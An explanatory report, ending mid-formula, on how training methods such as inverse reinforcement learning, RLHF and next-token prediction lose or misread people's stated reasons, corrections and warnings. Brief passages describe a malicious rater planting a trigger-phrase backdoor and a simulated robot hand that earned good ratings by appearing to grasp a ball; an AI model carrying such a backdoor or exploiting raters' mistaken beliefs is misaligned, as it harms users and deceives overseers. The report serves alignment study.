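# When Learning Systems Ignore What People Explicitly Say in Their Training Data

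## What it means for a learning system to ignore what people say

Developers train most machine-learning systems on records of what people have written, done or judged, such as web pages, videos of people at work and ratings of a chatbot's answers. These records contain a good deal of explicit communication, which is words that state a wish, an instruction, a reason, a correction or a warning. A system ignores explicit communication when such words accompany the behaviour or ratings it learns from, but it acts as though nobody had said them. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want. The philosopher LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Even if that claim is too strong, losing the words matters, because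 a short remark can reverse what a system should learn from a long recording.

Suppose a man films himself tidying his kitchen for a company that trains household robots. He stacks the dirty plates in the sink and says, "only because the dishwasher is broken". A robot that learned from the recording later tidies a kitchen where the dishwasher works, and it still stacks the plates in the sink.

The man is invented, but real people do his job. In *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, Hadid (2026) reported for NPR on people who record their housework for robot developers. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) reported for CNN that one firm, Micro1, has about 4,000 people recording in 71 countries, who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month.

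### Three ways to lose the sentence

The simplest explanation for the robot's mistake is that the words never reached it. Workstream's *Participant Guide*, written for people who film this kind of footage, lists washing dishes among the suitable activities and also contains the line "do not narrate unless instructed". Build AI's *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset from 2025, holds 100,405 hours of first-person video from 14,228 factory workers, and no audio. Reka (2026) released 10,865 hours of household routines, dishes included, and attached captions to most of it, but software writes those captions from the picture. The fields that Reka lists for each captioned clip include activity labels from the person who did the filming and no transcript of speech. Such a caption can record that someone put plates in the sink. It can't supply the reason, since a broken dishwasher with its door shut looks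 just like a working one. (Silence has its uses, too. Workstream forbids recording other people's private conversations, and a video without sound can't leak them.)

Alternatively, the learner receives the words only as text or sound to predict. *End-to-end Generative Pretraining for Multimodal Video Captioning* (Seo, Nagrani and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to produce a speaker's next utterance from video frames and transcribed speech. Given the kitchen video, such a model would get better at guessing that a person who stacks plates in a sink is about to mention a dishwasher. The method makes sense for captioning, which was the paper's goal. A robot would also need some step in training, or some spillover from prediction into action, that lets the sentence change where it puts the plates.

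Lastly, the learner may use the words but take them literally when the speaker meant more. Read literally, "only because the dishwasher is broken" gives the cause of one action on one day. It doesn't include the fact that plates normally go in the dishwasher, though any human visitor would conclude that they do. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which a person shows a robot arm a path that bends around a laptop and says only "Stay away". The phrase alone could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, and the path alone fits many preferences, but together they point to the laptop. Wentworth makes the general point in *communication prior as alignment strategy* (2020) that what words imply is not the same as their literal content. Researchers call a learner that uses only the dictionary meaning a literal listener, and one that also takes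 into account why the speaker chose those words a pragmatic listener.

These failures look identical from the outside, because the plates end up in the sink in every case, but their repairs have little in common. If the soundtrack was deleted before training, no improvement in the learner will recover it. If the learner merely predicts the words, the developer has to change the training so that the words affect behaviour. If the learner reads too literally, it needs a better account of why people say things. Seeing a deployed system disregard what people told it is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Most of the informative evidence comes from examining the data and the training method, or from experiments that vary one of them at a time.

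### What people say in the data

Explicit communication turns up in training data in several forms:

- Instructions state what the learner should do, such as "Stay away from my laptop", which Hwang and colleagues pair with a demonstration.
- Reasons state why someone acted or chose as they did. The remark about the dishwasher is one. Raters who compare chatbot answers write others: for Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, each rater justified each choice in 10 to 50 words.
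- Corrections state what the learner should have done instead. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, imagine a cleaning robot that recharges itself in the wrong room, and an owner who tells it, "You should have gone to the living room."
- Warnings mark something that nobody should copy or learn from. The makers of BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks for language models, put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers could keep those files out of training data. People call it a canary string.
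- Guidelines for raters state how to judge. Wang and colleagues told the people who rated multilingual answers to penalise a response in the wrong language, and asked those who rated computer code to check that it had enough explanatory comments.

Guidelines differ from the other cases because the learner usually has no access to them. A developer writes down what a good answer looks like, thousands of annotators read it, and the guidelines reach the model only through the choices those annotators make. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody had yet published research on how the framing of such instructions affects the result.

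### Four ways of learning from people

How much of this a system can use depends on how it learns. Four methods account for most of what follows.

Imitating demonstrations is the most direct method. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person, or a model, doing the task. The developer turns the recording into pairs of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them, then adjusts the learner until it produces the same action in the same situation. For the kitchen video, a typical pair would be a view of a dirty plate in the hand and a movement towards the sink. The learner does not need to represent why the person made that movement. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) applied this method to the video game Minecraft, using videos that players had put online. *STEVE-1* (2023), which builds on VPT, gives the scale as 70,000 hours of gameplay. People who post such videos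 often talk as they play, and sometimes explain what they are doing. OpenAI used transcripts of that talk only in preliminary experiments, which it described in an appendix.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose behind a demonstrator's behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome or action is, under which the behaviour would have been a sensible choice. The robot then plans its own actions to score well under that rule, so it can cope with a kitchen laid out differently from the one in the video. But many reward functions fit the same demonstration, as Hwang and colleagues explain. The man at the sink might prefer sinks, dislike bending down, or own a broken dishwasher. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly points out that when a demonstrator seems indifferent to some feature of the scene, the robot cannot tell from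 demonstrations alone whether the indifference is a true preference. Language can help rule out some of these explanations. *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018) compared narrated recordings with "silent" ones and found that narration reduced the amount of data the robot needed. Hwang and colleagues needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that had the same instructions, because they made better use of them, with a language model working out which parts of the scene each instruction made relevant.

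Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training process then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training uses every token, but treats them all the same way, as something to predict. If a programmer writes "never use this function, it has a security hole" on a web page and then prints the function, training raises the probability of both the warning and the faulty code that follows it.

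Developers usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after training a model on next-token prediction. Feedback here means any human response that developers use to change a learner's behaviour. As Casper and colleagues describe the method, the model produces outputs and people evaluate them, most often through preference comparisons, in which they judge which of two outputs is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to reproduce those judgements as scores. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that score highly. Casper and colleagues trace the approach to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn an actor's goals from behaviour. This origin may help explain why the method relies on what raters choose and has no obvious place for what they say. Hwang and colleagues point out that a single comparison carries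 at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

For the NVIDIA dataset, three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, and each wrote a reason. Wang and colleagues then took the three scores that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. A conventional reward model trains on that number without using the reasons, which remain in the published dataset but can't be averaged. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that language can convey far more per evaluation than a choice does, but they say it is hard to capture in a reward model because people speak imprecisely and cultures use language differently.

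### Training data, not the current prompt

This report is about what a system learns from the things people say in its training data or feedback. Disobeying an instruction in the current prompt, as when a chatbot answers in English after its user asked for French, is a different failure. A model might follow every instruction its users type and still have learned nothing from the reasons its raters wrote down. A user's complaint about an answer is part of a prompt at first, but it becomes training data if the developer later trains on that conversation.

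### When a learner should set the words aside

Ignoring what people say is sometimes correct, because people misspeak, lie, quote others, and change their minds. The man in the kitchen may say his dishwasher is broken when it works and he just hates emptying it. The recording may also include instructions from a cookery programme on his radio that nobody in the room means to follow. Even if the dishwasher was broken when he spoke, his remark stops applying once it has been repaired.

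Research on learning from people describes several kinds of unreliable speakers. When Sumers and colleagues paired up strangers to play a teaching game, some of the teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Casper and colleagues warn that raters, who often earn a fixed sum per example, have an incentive to cut corners. A malicious rater could easily sabotage a system that treated everything in its training data as reliable, for example by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears, which would create a hidden flaw in the model.

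A developer can also disregard someone's words and still respect the wish behind them. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, so text containing it evidently got into their training data. This doesn't prove that the test questions got in too, because people also include the string in discussions of the benchmark. The post reports that Google chooses not to filter by the string and uses other methods. A reply from someone with direct knowledge of Gemini describes a filter that looks for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not the string is present, and calls this the stronger approach. The post's author thinks it is weaker because it can miss benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude. The two disagree about how well the filter works but agree on the purpose of the warning.

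One experiment suggests that a learner can do better without people's reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model to write out a rater's explanation and then name the better answer, and another to name only the better answer. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the model with explanations scored 88.1 and the model without them 90.0. Wang and colleagues think the model probably learns why one answer beats another more effectively by working it out itself than from human explanations. They add that other data could lead to a different conclusion, because they had only about 6,600 tasks and raters wrote in a free-form way. The experiment used explanations only as text for the model to produce, so the result is evidence against that use and much weaker evidence about the value of reasons in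 general. RewardBench also checks only which answer a model prefers, so a model could get full marks even if it picked the right answers on grounds its raters had explicitly rejected.

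## How standard training methods discard or misread words

Common training methods adjust a learner to improve its score on an objective, a formula that measures how well the learner is doing. If the formula has no term for a sentence someone spoke, that sentence can't affect the result, however clear it was. This happens even though no common training method contains a rule for disregarding speech.

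### Inverse reinforcement learning

To infer a purpose from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how purposes produce behaviour. The usual choice is the softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people mostly pick what is best for them and pick worse options more rarely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* as

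$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over everything the person could have picked, and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts it to someone who is still learning what they like.

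The person in this model acts only to complete the task. He puts a plate somewhere because he wants it there, never to show anyone anything, and he doesn't talk.

Take the man who stacks his plates in the sink, and suppose the robot considers just two reward functions. Under the "sink" function, a plate in the sink is worth 1 and a plate in the dishwasher 0. Under the "dishwasher" function, the values are the other way round. Set β to 2, and let the robot start out thinking the two equally likely. Then a plate goes into the sink. The softmax formula gives that action a probability of 88% under the sink function and 12% under the dishwasher function. Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened:

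$$P(\text{sink function} \mid \text{plate in sink}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

If the robot treats every plate as a separate choice, its confidence in the sink function reaches 99.8% after three plates, so a longer recording makes it more confident in the wrong answer. Allowing in advance for a one-in-twenty chance that the dishwasher is broken barely helps, because the robot still assigns the sink function a probability of 85% after one plate.

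The answer is still 88% when "only because the dishwasher is broken" is put back on the soundtrack, because the formula contains only options and rewards. The developer has to add something to account for the words, and the result depends heavily on what they add.

Suppose the robot takes from the man's remark only the fact that the dishwasher is broken. Under the dishwasher function, loading a broken machine is worth, say, −1, against 0 for the sink, so this function also gives the sink a probability of 88%. Both functions then predict what he did with the plate equally well, and the robot's probability for the sink function returns to 50%. The fact cancels the misleading evidence but doesn't reveal what the man likes. To learn that, the robot has to treat the remark itself as evidence too. If a man with the dishwasher function would say such a thing one time in five, and a man with the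 sink function one time in a hundred, the probability of the sink function falls to about 5%. These frequencies are invented, but the probability would fall with any others that make the remark likelier from a man with the dishwasher function.

Leaving speech out is a modelling decision, not a mathematical necessity. Jeon and colleagues show that a sentence can be included in the same formula as other kinds of human feedback if it is treated as a choice among the things the person might have said. The developer must first specify which robot behaviour each sentence stands for.

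Systems that do use language can still lose part of it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a common two-step design that uses a person's words to work out which action they want, then infers the reward from that action alone. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" gets the right flight. But if that flight is also the expensive one, a system that kept only the choice can't tell whether the customer prefers JetBlue or expensive flights, even though the customer asked for JetBlue by name.

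Lin and colleagues tested an alternative with pairs of online workers. One worker received a hidden set of preferences over eight features of flights and described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. This produced 2,568 messages. On the same messages, a model that treated each one as both a reference to a flight and a description of the speaker's tastes was a modest 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated it only as a reference to a flight.

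### Preference comparisons

With only two options to choose from, the softmax formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Reward models for chatbots usually rest on it. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Only the gap between the scores matters: equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means 88%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred answers become as probable as possible under the formula.

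Suppose someone asks a chatbot to convert 30 °C to Fahrenheit. One answer is "86, as any child could tell you", and the other is courteous but wrong. The rater picks the rude answer and comments "correct but rude". The training data records only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, so the comment is lost. Now imagine a simple reward model that scores answers on correctness and rudeness, with a weight for each that starts at zero. The chosen answer has both properties and the rejected answer has neither, so the first training step raises both weights by the same amount, and the model now scores rude answers higher despite the rater's complaint. Further training may correct this if the dataset has enough comparisons in which a polite correct answer beats a rude correct one.

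The limit of one bit per comparison comes from information theory. If *p* is the probability that A wins, then learning the winner conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when A and B are equally likely to win. If the developer could already predict the winner with 90% confidence, it is 0.47 bits. A reason that could equally well have been any of sixteen would convey four bits.

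A real choice can carry much less than one bit of information about which answer is better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who don't look equally hard at every pair, by multiplying the true difference in quality by the attention the rater gave. A rater who gives no attention chooses at random, so the label has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about which answer is better. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to find out which answer is better. When raters split evenly, the developer can't tell whether the answers are equally good or differ greatly in a way that is hard to spot. A short comment from the rater, such as "both fine" or "didn't run the code", could resolve the ambiguity.

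Comparisons also leave out how strongly the rater prefers one option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value type A actions at 1. They value type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, where they overlook the actions' value. Type A wins most comparisons, although type B is worth at least 4 on average.

Reducing the votes to a single score also loses information, though apparently not much. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each win rate into a lead in points, and these leads must add up. If model A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, A must lead C by two. The votes departed from this rule by more than chance would explain, so no single score fits them exactly. But the best single score lost only about 0.0034 bits per comparison,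 and pooling many voters and prompts can produce such mismatches by itself. More information is probably lost because nobody recorded it in the first place.

Standard training methods don't record what the rater thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and they gave it good marks. The training treated those marks as ratings of what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré propose treating them as ratings of what the rater believed it had done, which requires a model of the rater's beliefs. A comment like "good grip" would have revealed the mistake.

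The written guidelines for raters are lost in the same way. Suppose they tell raters to prefer an answer that sends people with chest pain to a doctor. The reward model has to learn that rule from the raters' choices, and it can't if no comparison in the dataset involves chest pain. Researchers sometimes try to reconstruct the reasons for choices afterwards. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes asking a language model to guess, from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, what might explain each vote, such as a liking for concise responses. A sensible guess may still not be the voter's reason. The reliance on choices is widespread in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely on "preferences" instead.

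Developers can deliberately restore the words that standard training discards. *C2* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a written list of criteria, judges whether the list is helpful or misleading, and then picks the better answer. But *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found with simulated robots that supplying the words alone may achieve little.

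Their robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons the larger cube was always red, so a reward model could explain every choice by colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still preferred the right behaviour:

| Reward model | Accuracy after the colour swap |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 54% |
| Comparisons only, two tasks | 60% |
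| Two tasks, reasons added as an extra training target | 62% |
| Two tasks, reasons used to isolate the relevant feature | 82% |

Before the swap, all these models scored at least 94%. The stated reason was always that "the cube is larger". The most successful method turns that sentence into a direction in the model's internal representation of the robot's behaviour. It then trains the model so that differences along that direction account for the preference, and penalises any other difference in value between the two behaviours. The method still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

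This was close to the easiest possible case, because a program supplied the reasons, which were always true and always the same. The low scores are more informative. Every model also received the task description, which mentioned the larger cube, yet most did little better than guessing once the colours changed. When the robot worked from camera images, the model trained for one task on comparisons alone scored 17%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to go for the red cube.

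### Fine-tuning on chats

Developers commonly turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations. This is imitation, with the conversation so far as the situation and the next token of the assistant's reply as the action. They usually apply a loss mask, which decides which tokens count as training targets:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 inside the assistant's replies and 0 elsewhere. The model reads the user's words as context, but training doesn't push it to produce them. This is because the developer wants a model that answers users rather than imitates them.

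Even with masking, training teaches the model which replies go with which requests, so a model trained on thousands of requests followed by compliant replies learns to comply. But a user's wish affects training only through how the recorded assistant responded to it. If a user writes "please stop apologising" and the recorded reply begins with "Sorry about that", training makes an apology more likely after that request.

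Standard training handles corrections worse, because a correction comes after the reply it corrects. Suppose a user asks for a summary in French, gets one in English, writes "I asked for French", and then gets the French one. If the developer trains on both replies, the model learns to predict the English summary from the text before it, which doesn't include the complaint. The mask keeps the complaint itself from being a target. Training therefore makes an English reply to a request for French more likely, while also teaching the model to fix the mistake once somebody objects. Without the mask, the model would learn to predict the objection too, but the English summary would still be a target. The developer can drop the failed reply or train only on the last one, but a person or a program first has to notice that the user complained.

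### Next-token prediction

Pretraining has no mask of this kind, so on the web page that warns against a function and then prints it, both the warning *W* and the faulty code *C* are targets. The model's loss on the page is

$$-\log p(W) - \log p(C \mid W)$$

and training lowers the loss by raising both probabilities. Suppose, treating each passage as a single item, that a model gives the warning a probability of 0.2 and then gives the code 0.5. Its loss is 2.3, using natural logarithms. Another model "heeds" the warning and gives the code a probability of only 0.01. Its loss is 6.2, and training will push it towards writing the code.

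A model trained to predict text is correct to expect a piece of code after a warning about it, because pages that warn about code often go on to show it. Information about what a security hole is also helps the model predict the code and the comments underneath. The training objective therefore favours using the warning to predict what follows, but not making the code less likely because of it. Experiments are needed to find out what such a model writes later, when someone asks for working code and the prompt contains no warning. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as a way to go beyond modelling the training text, towards text that people rate highly, but this brings back the problem of what the ratings leave out.

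### Knowing a wish and acting on it

A capable language model might seem to make the loss of people's words harmless. Asked why the man put his plates in the sink, such a model will mention the dishwasher and probably add that he would normally use it. The 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* supports this view with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended, even where their literal words differed. The essay proposes that developers could soon ask such a model how good an outcome is and use the answers as an adequate stand-in for human values. If so, a lost comment would hardly matter, because the model could supply the missing reason. The NVIDIA reward model that did slightly better without its raters' explanations fits this view.

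The standard reply takes its name from an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A system can represent a wish accurately and still pursue something else, because nothing connects the representation to what the system pursues. People read the slogan in two ways. According to the 2023 essay, Bensinger was warning about a system that follows the goal its programmers wrote down exactly as written, whatever they meant. Others at MIRI stress that it is hard to get a system to care about any chosen goal at all.

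Bensinger's argument was about goals that programmers write by hand, which language models don't have, but it also applies to training objectives. A system represents a wish if someone can recover the wish from it, for instance by asking. The wish guides the system if changing only that wish in the data would have changed the system's behaviour. Next-token prediction strongly encourages a model to represent what people say they want, but doesn't encourage it to let those wishes guide its behaviour beyond predicting the text. The cube experiment shows this gap between representing a wish and being guided by it on a small scale, although its reward models were far simpler than a modern language model and understood much less.

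Today's instruction-following models support an important part of the objection, because understanding what people mean is no longer the main obstacle for everyday requests. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly realistic picture of AI going wrong. The 2023 essay predicted that systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at such tasks, and that prediction has held up well for ordinary instructions.

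Language models follow instructions because developers trained them on replies that did so, and on comparisons that favored such replies. This training teaches them to follow requests in the current prompt, but it doesn't make them learn from a rater's comment or a warning on a web page in the same way. The training objective, not the model's understanding, determines how each example changes the model. A model that understands the comment "correct but rude" will still become ruder if the objective favors rude replies.

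A developer can use that understanding by having a model read the comments, drop the replies that users objected to, or grade answers against written criteria. Some developers also train models on a written description of how they should behave. All of these methods are additions to the standard objectives. The review of 94 papers notes that researchers are replacing human annotators with models that act as judges, and warns that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values that models end up with. A judge that relies on its general knowledge will also mark the dishwasher as the right place for plates, which is correct for most kitchens but wrong for the man who prefers the sink, even if he said so on the recording.

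## Reading a message as an attempt to be understood

Besides drawing on general knowledge about kitchens, a listener can work out what "only because the dishwasher is broken" means by asking why the man said it. The philosopher Paul Grice developed the best-known theory of this kind of reasoning. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, he coined "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without literally stating it. Grice assumed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. *Conversational Implicature* lists four maxims that cooperative speakers generally follow: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

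A listener who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims can learn more than the words state. The fault in the dishwasher would be irrelevant if it had not affected where the plates went, so the man presumably uses the dishwasher when it works. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that depends on how much information the speaker provides. People take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

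Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The man could add "and when it works, I leave them on the table". A learner should therefore treat an implicature as probable rather than certain, which makes probability theory a natural way to describe it.

### The listeners as formulas

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, build on a standard model called the Rational Speech Act framework. It starts with a literal listener, who hears an utterance *u* and rules out every meaning *w* of which it is false:

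$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto T(u, w)\,P(w)$$

Here $T(u,w)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of that meaning and 0 otherwise, $P(w)$ is how likely the meaning was beforehand, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. A speaker then picks words with that listener in mind:

$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto e^{\beta U(u, w)}$$

This is the softmax formula again, applied to sentences instead of plates. *U* measures how well an utterance serves a speaker who means *w*, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one. The pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

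$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

To do this, the pragmatic listener needs to know what else the speaker could have said and what the speaker was trying to achieve.

### Three objects and three messages

Wentworth works through a small example in *communication prior as alignment strategy*. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She may send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both know these rules in advance, and Bob starts out thinking the three objects equally likely.

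If Bob considers only whether each message is true, he gets these probabilities:

| Message | Red triangle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "My object is red" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "This is not a pipe" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Bob also knows that Alice chose her message to make him as confident as possible in the right object, so he looks for the highest number in each column. For the circle, Alice would say "round", which gives the circle a probability of 1, compared with 1/2 for "red" and 1/3 for "not a pipe". For the triangle, she would say "red", which gives the triangle a probability of 1/2. For the square, she would say "not a pipe", the only true message.

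Bob now removes every entry that isn't the highest in its column and rescales each row. In the row for "red", the circle disappears because Alice had a better message for it, which leaves the triangle. In the row for "not a pipe", the triangle and the circle both disappear, which leaves the square. A sentence that conveyed nothing when read literally now identifies the object completely. As a formula, each round of this reasoning is

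$$P_{k+1}(X \mid M) \propto B_k(M, X)\,P_0(X \mid M)$$

where $P_0$ is the table above, and $B_k(M,X)$ is 1 if no other message gives object *X* a higher probability under $P_k$, and 0 otherwise. A second round changes nothing, so the calculation stops. Wentworth calls the assumption behind it a communication prior: before hearing anything, Bob already believes that Alice chooses her words in order to communicate.

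The certainty comes from assuming that Alice always picks the best message. Other assumptions about her give other answers, even though the objects, the messages and the words' literal meanings stay the same:

| What Bob assumes about Alice | "Red" means the triangle | "Not a pipe" means the square |
|---|---|---|
| Only that her message is true | 50% | 33% |
| She picks a true message at random | 60% | 55% |
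| She picks messages in proportion to the probability they give her object | 69% | 63% |
| She always picks the best message | 100% | 100% |

Even a careless Alice's message gives Bob some information. She has three true messages to choose from when she has the circle and only two when she has the triangle, so she says "red" more often when she has the triangle. But if Bob assumes that a careless Alice is a perfect one, he will be certain she has the triangle when he hears "red", though he should be only 60% sure.

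Bob also has to know which messages were available. Suppose he knows that Alice could have said "My object is a triangle." Then "Red" isn't the best message for any object, so the formula can't assign it a meaning. In a real kitchen, there is no end to what a person might have said, so a robot has to guess which alternatives are relevant.

### Why the fixed point leaves several answers

Wentworth also tries to replace the rounds with a single condition. Bob's final probabilities should already take into account that Alice chose her message to suit those same final probabilities:

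$$P(X \mid M) \propto B(M, X)\,P_0(X \mid M)$$

with *B* now calculated from *P* itself. A set of probabilities that satisfies such a condition is called a fixed point. The answer from the rounds is one, but even this small game has another. Suppose Bob takes both "round" and "red" to mean the circle, and takes "not a pipe" to mean the triangle or the square with equal probability. With the triangle, Alice's best message is now "not a pipe", because "red" would send Bob to the circle. Her choices match his readings, so the condition holds, although Bob will identify the object only two times in three on average.

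Some games have several perfect solutions. Suppose Alice has either a coin or a key, and can say only "This is not a pipe" or "This is not a hat". The first sentence could stand for the coin and the second for the key, or the reverse. Either convention works perfectly if Alice and Bob both use it. Starting from the literal meanings doesn't help them choose one, because both sentences are true of both objects. Bob still gives each object a 50% chance, however many rounds he completes.

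Wentworth concludes that, in general, messages can be matched to objects in many ways that fit their literal meaning, and each player's best choice depends on what the other expects. The rounds give a single answer because they start from the messages' literal meanings. So for a machine that learns from people, reasoning about cooperation can't replace evidence about how those people actually talk.

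### Signals other than sentences

The same reasoning applies to anything a person chose from a set of alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot. Normally the robot treats that function as the definition of its task. In inverse reward design, it treats the function as evidence about what the engineer wanted, on the assumption that engineers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

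$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward function the engineer wrote and $r^*$ is the one she intended. The expectation is the value, under $r^*$, of the path ξ the robot would take in the training environment $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde r$. Bayes' rule then turns this likelihood into a probability for each possible intention.

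In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Any value she might have given lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her silence about lava isn't evidence that she considers it harmless. The robot should therefore stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

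Uncertainty alone wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava. If crossing lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, with every value equally likely, the average is zero, and a robot that plans for the average would still favor a shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample several reward functions that fitted the evidence and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square and no label for the terrain. The designer's reward function was fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares, with no examples of lava. The robot that treated this function as evidence still avoided the lava, while one that took it literally often didn't. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort every square into one of the three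 familiar types and based the rewards on its output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot faced a harder inference, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with reward functions based on the raw sensor readings. A robot that plans this cautiously would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The designers in these tests were simulated, so the results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about how real engineers make mistakes.

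Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to many more signals, under the name reward-rational choice. The softmax formula stays the same from one signal to the next. The developer changes the list of things the person could have done instead, and the grounding function, which links each of them to robot behaviour:

| Signal | The alternative | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the robot off | Leaving it on | Stopping there, and carrying on as planned |
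| Pushing its arm aside | Other pushes | The path after this push, and the paths after other pushes |
| Punishing it | Rewarding it | The behaviour the person expected, and what the robot did |
| A carpet with no footprints | A worn carpet | Past behaviour that would leave each |
| An instruction | Other instructions | Behaviour that fits each instruction |

The last row leads to the same reasoning as Grice's. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still forever, but someone who wanted that would have said so. The robot should therefore do its task and stay dry. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula for language is equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model.

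They also noticed that a person's choice between kinds of feedback is informative. In one simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path around lava or switch the robot off. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that none of the available corrections would have been good enough. Robots that made this inference chose better behaviour later. By the same logic, a user who writes a paragraph instead of clicking a thumbs-down button probably has something to say that the button couldn't express.

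### When the model of the speaker is wrong

A speaker may care about one occasion or about many, and the same sentence then supports different conclusions. "Put the plates in the sink" could be about tonight or about every night. Sumers and colleagues studied this with simulated mushroom pickers. The speaker knows which features make a mushroom tasty or toxic, sees the first patch that the listener will visit, and sends one message. It can be an instruction to pick a particular mushroom, or a description that assigns a value to a feature such as being blue. The speaker's aim is for the listener to gather good mushrooms, whether or not the message is strictly true:

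$$U = U_{\text{present}} + (H - 1)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

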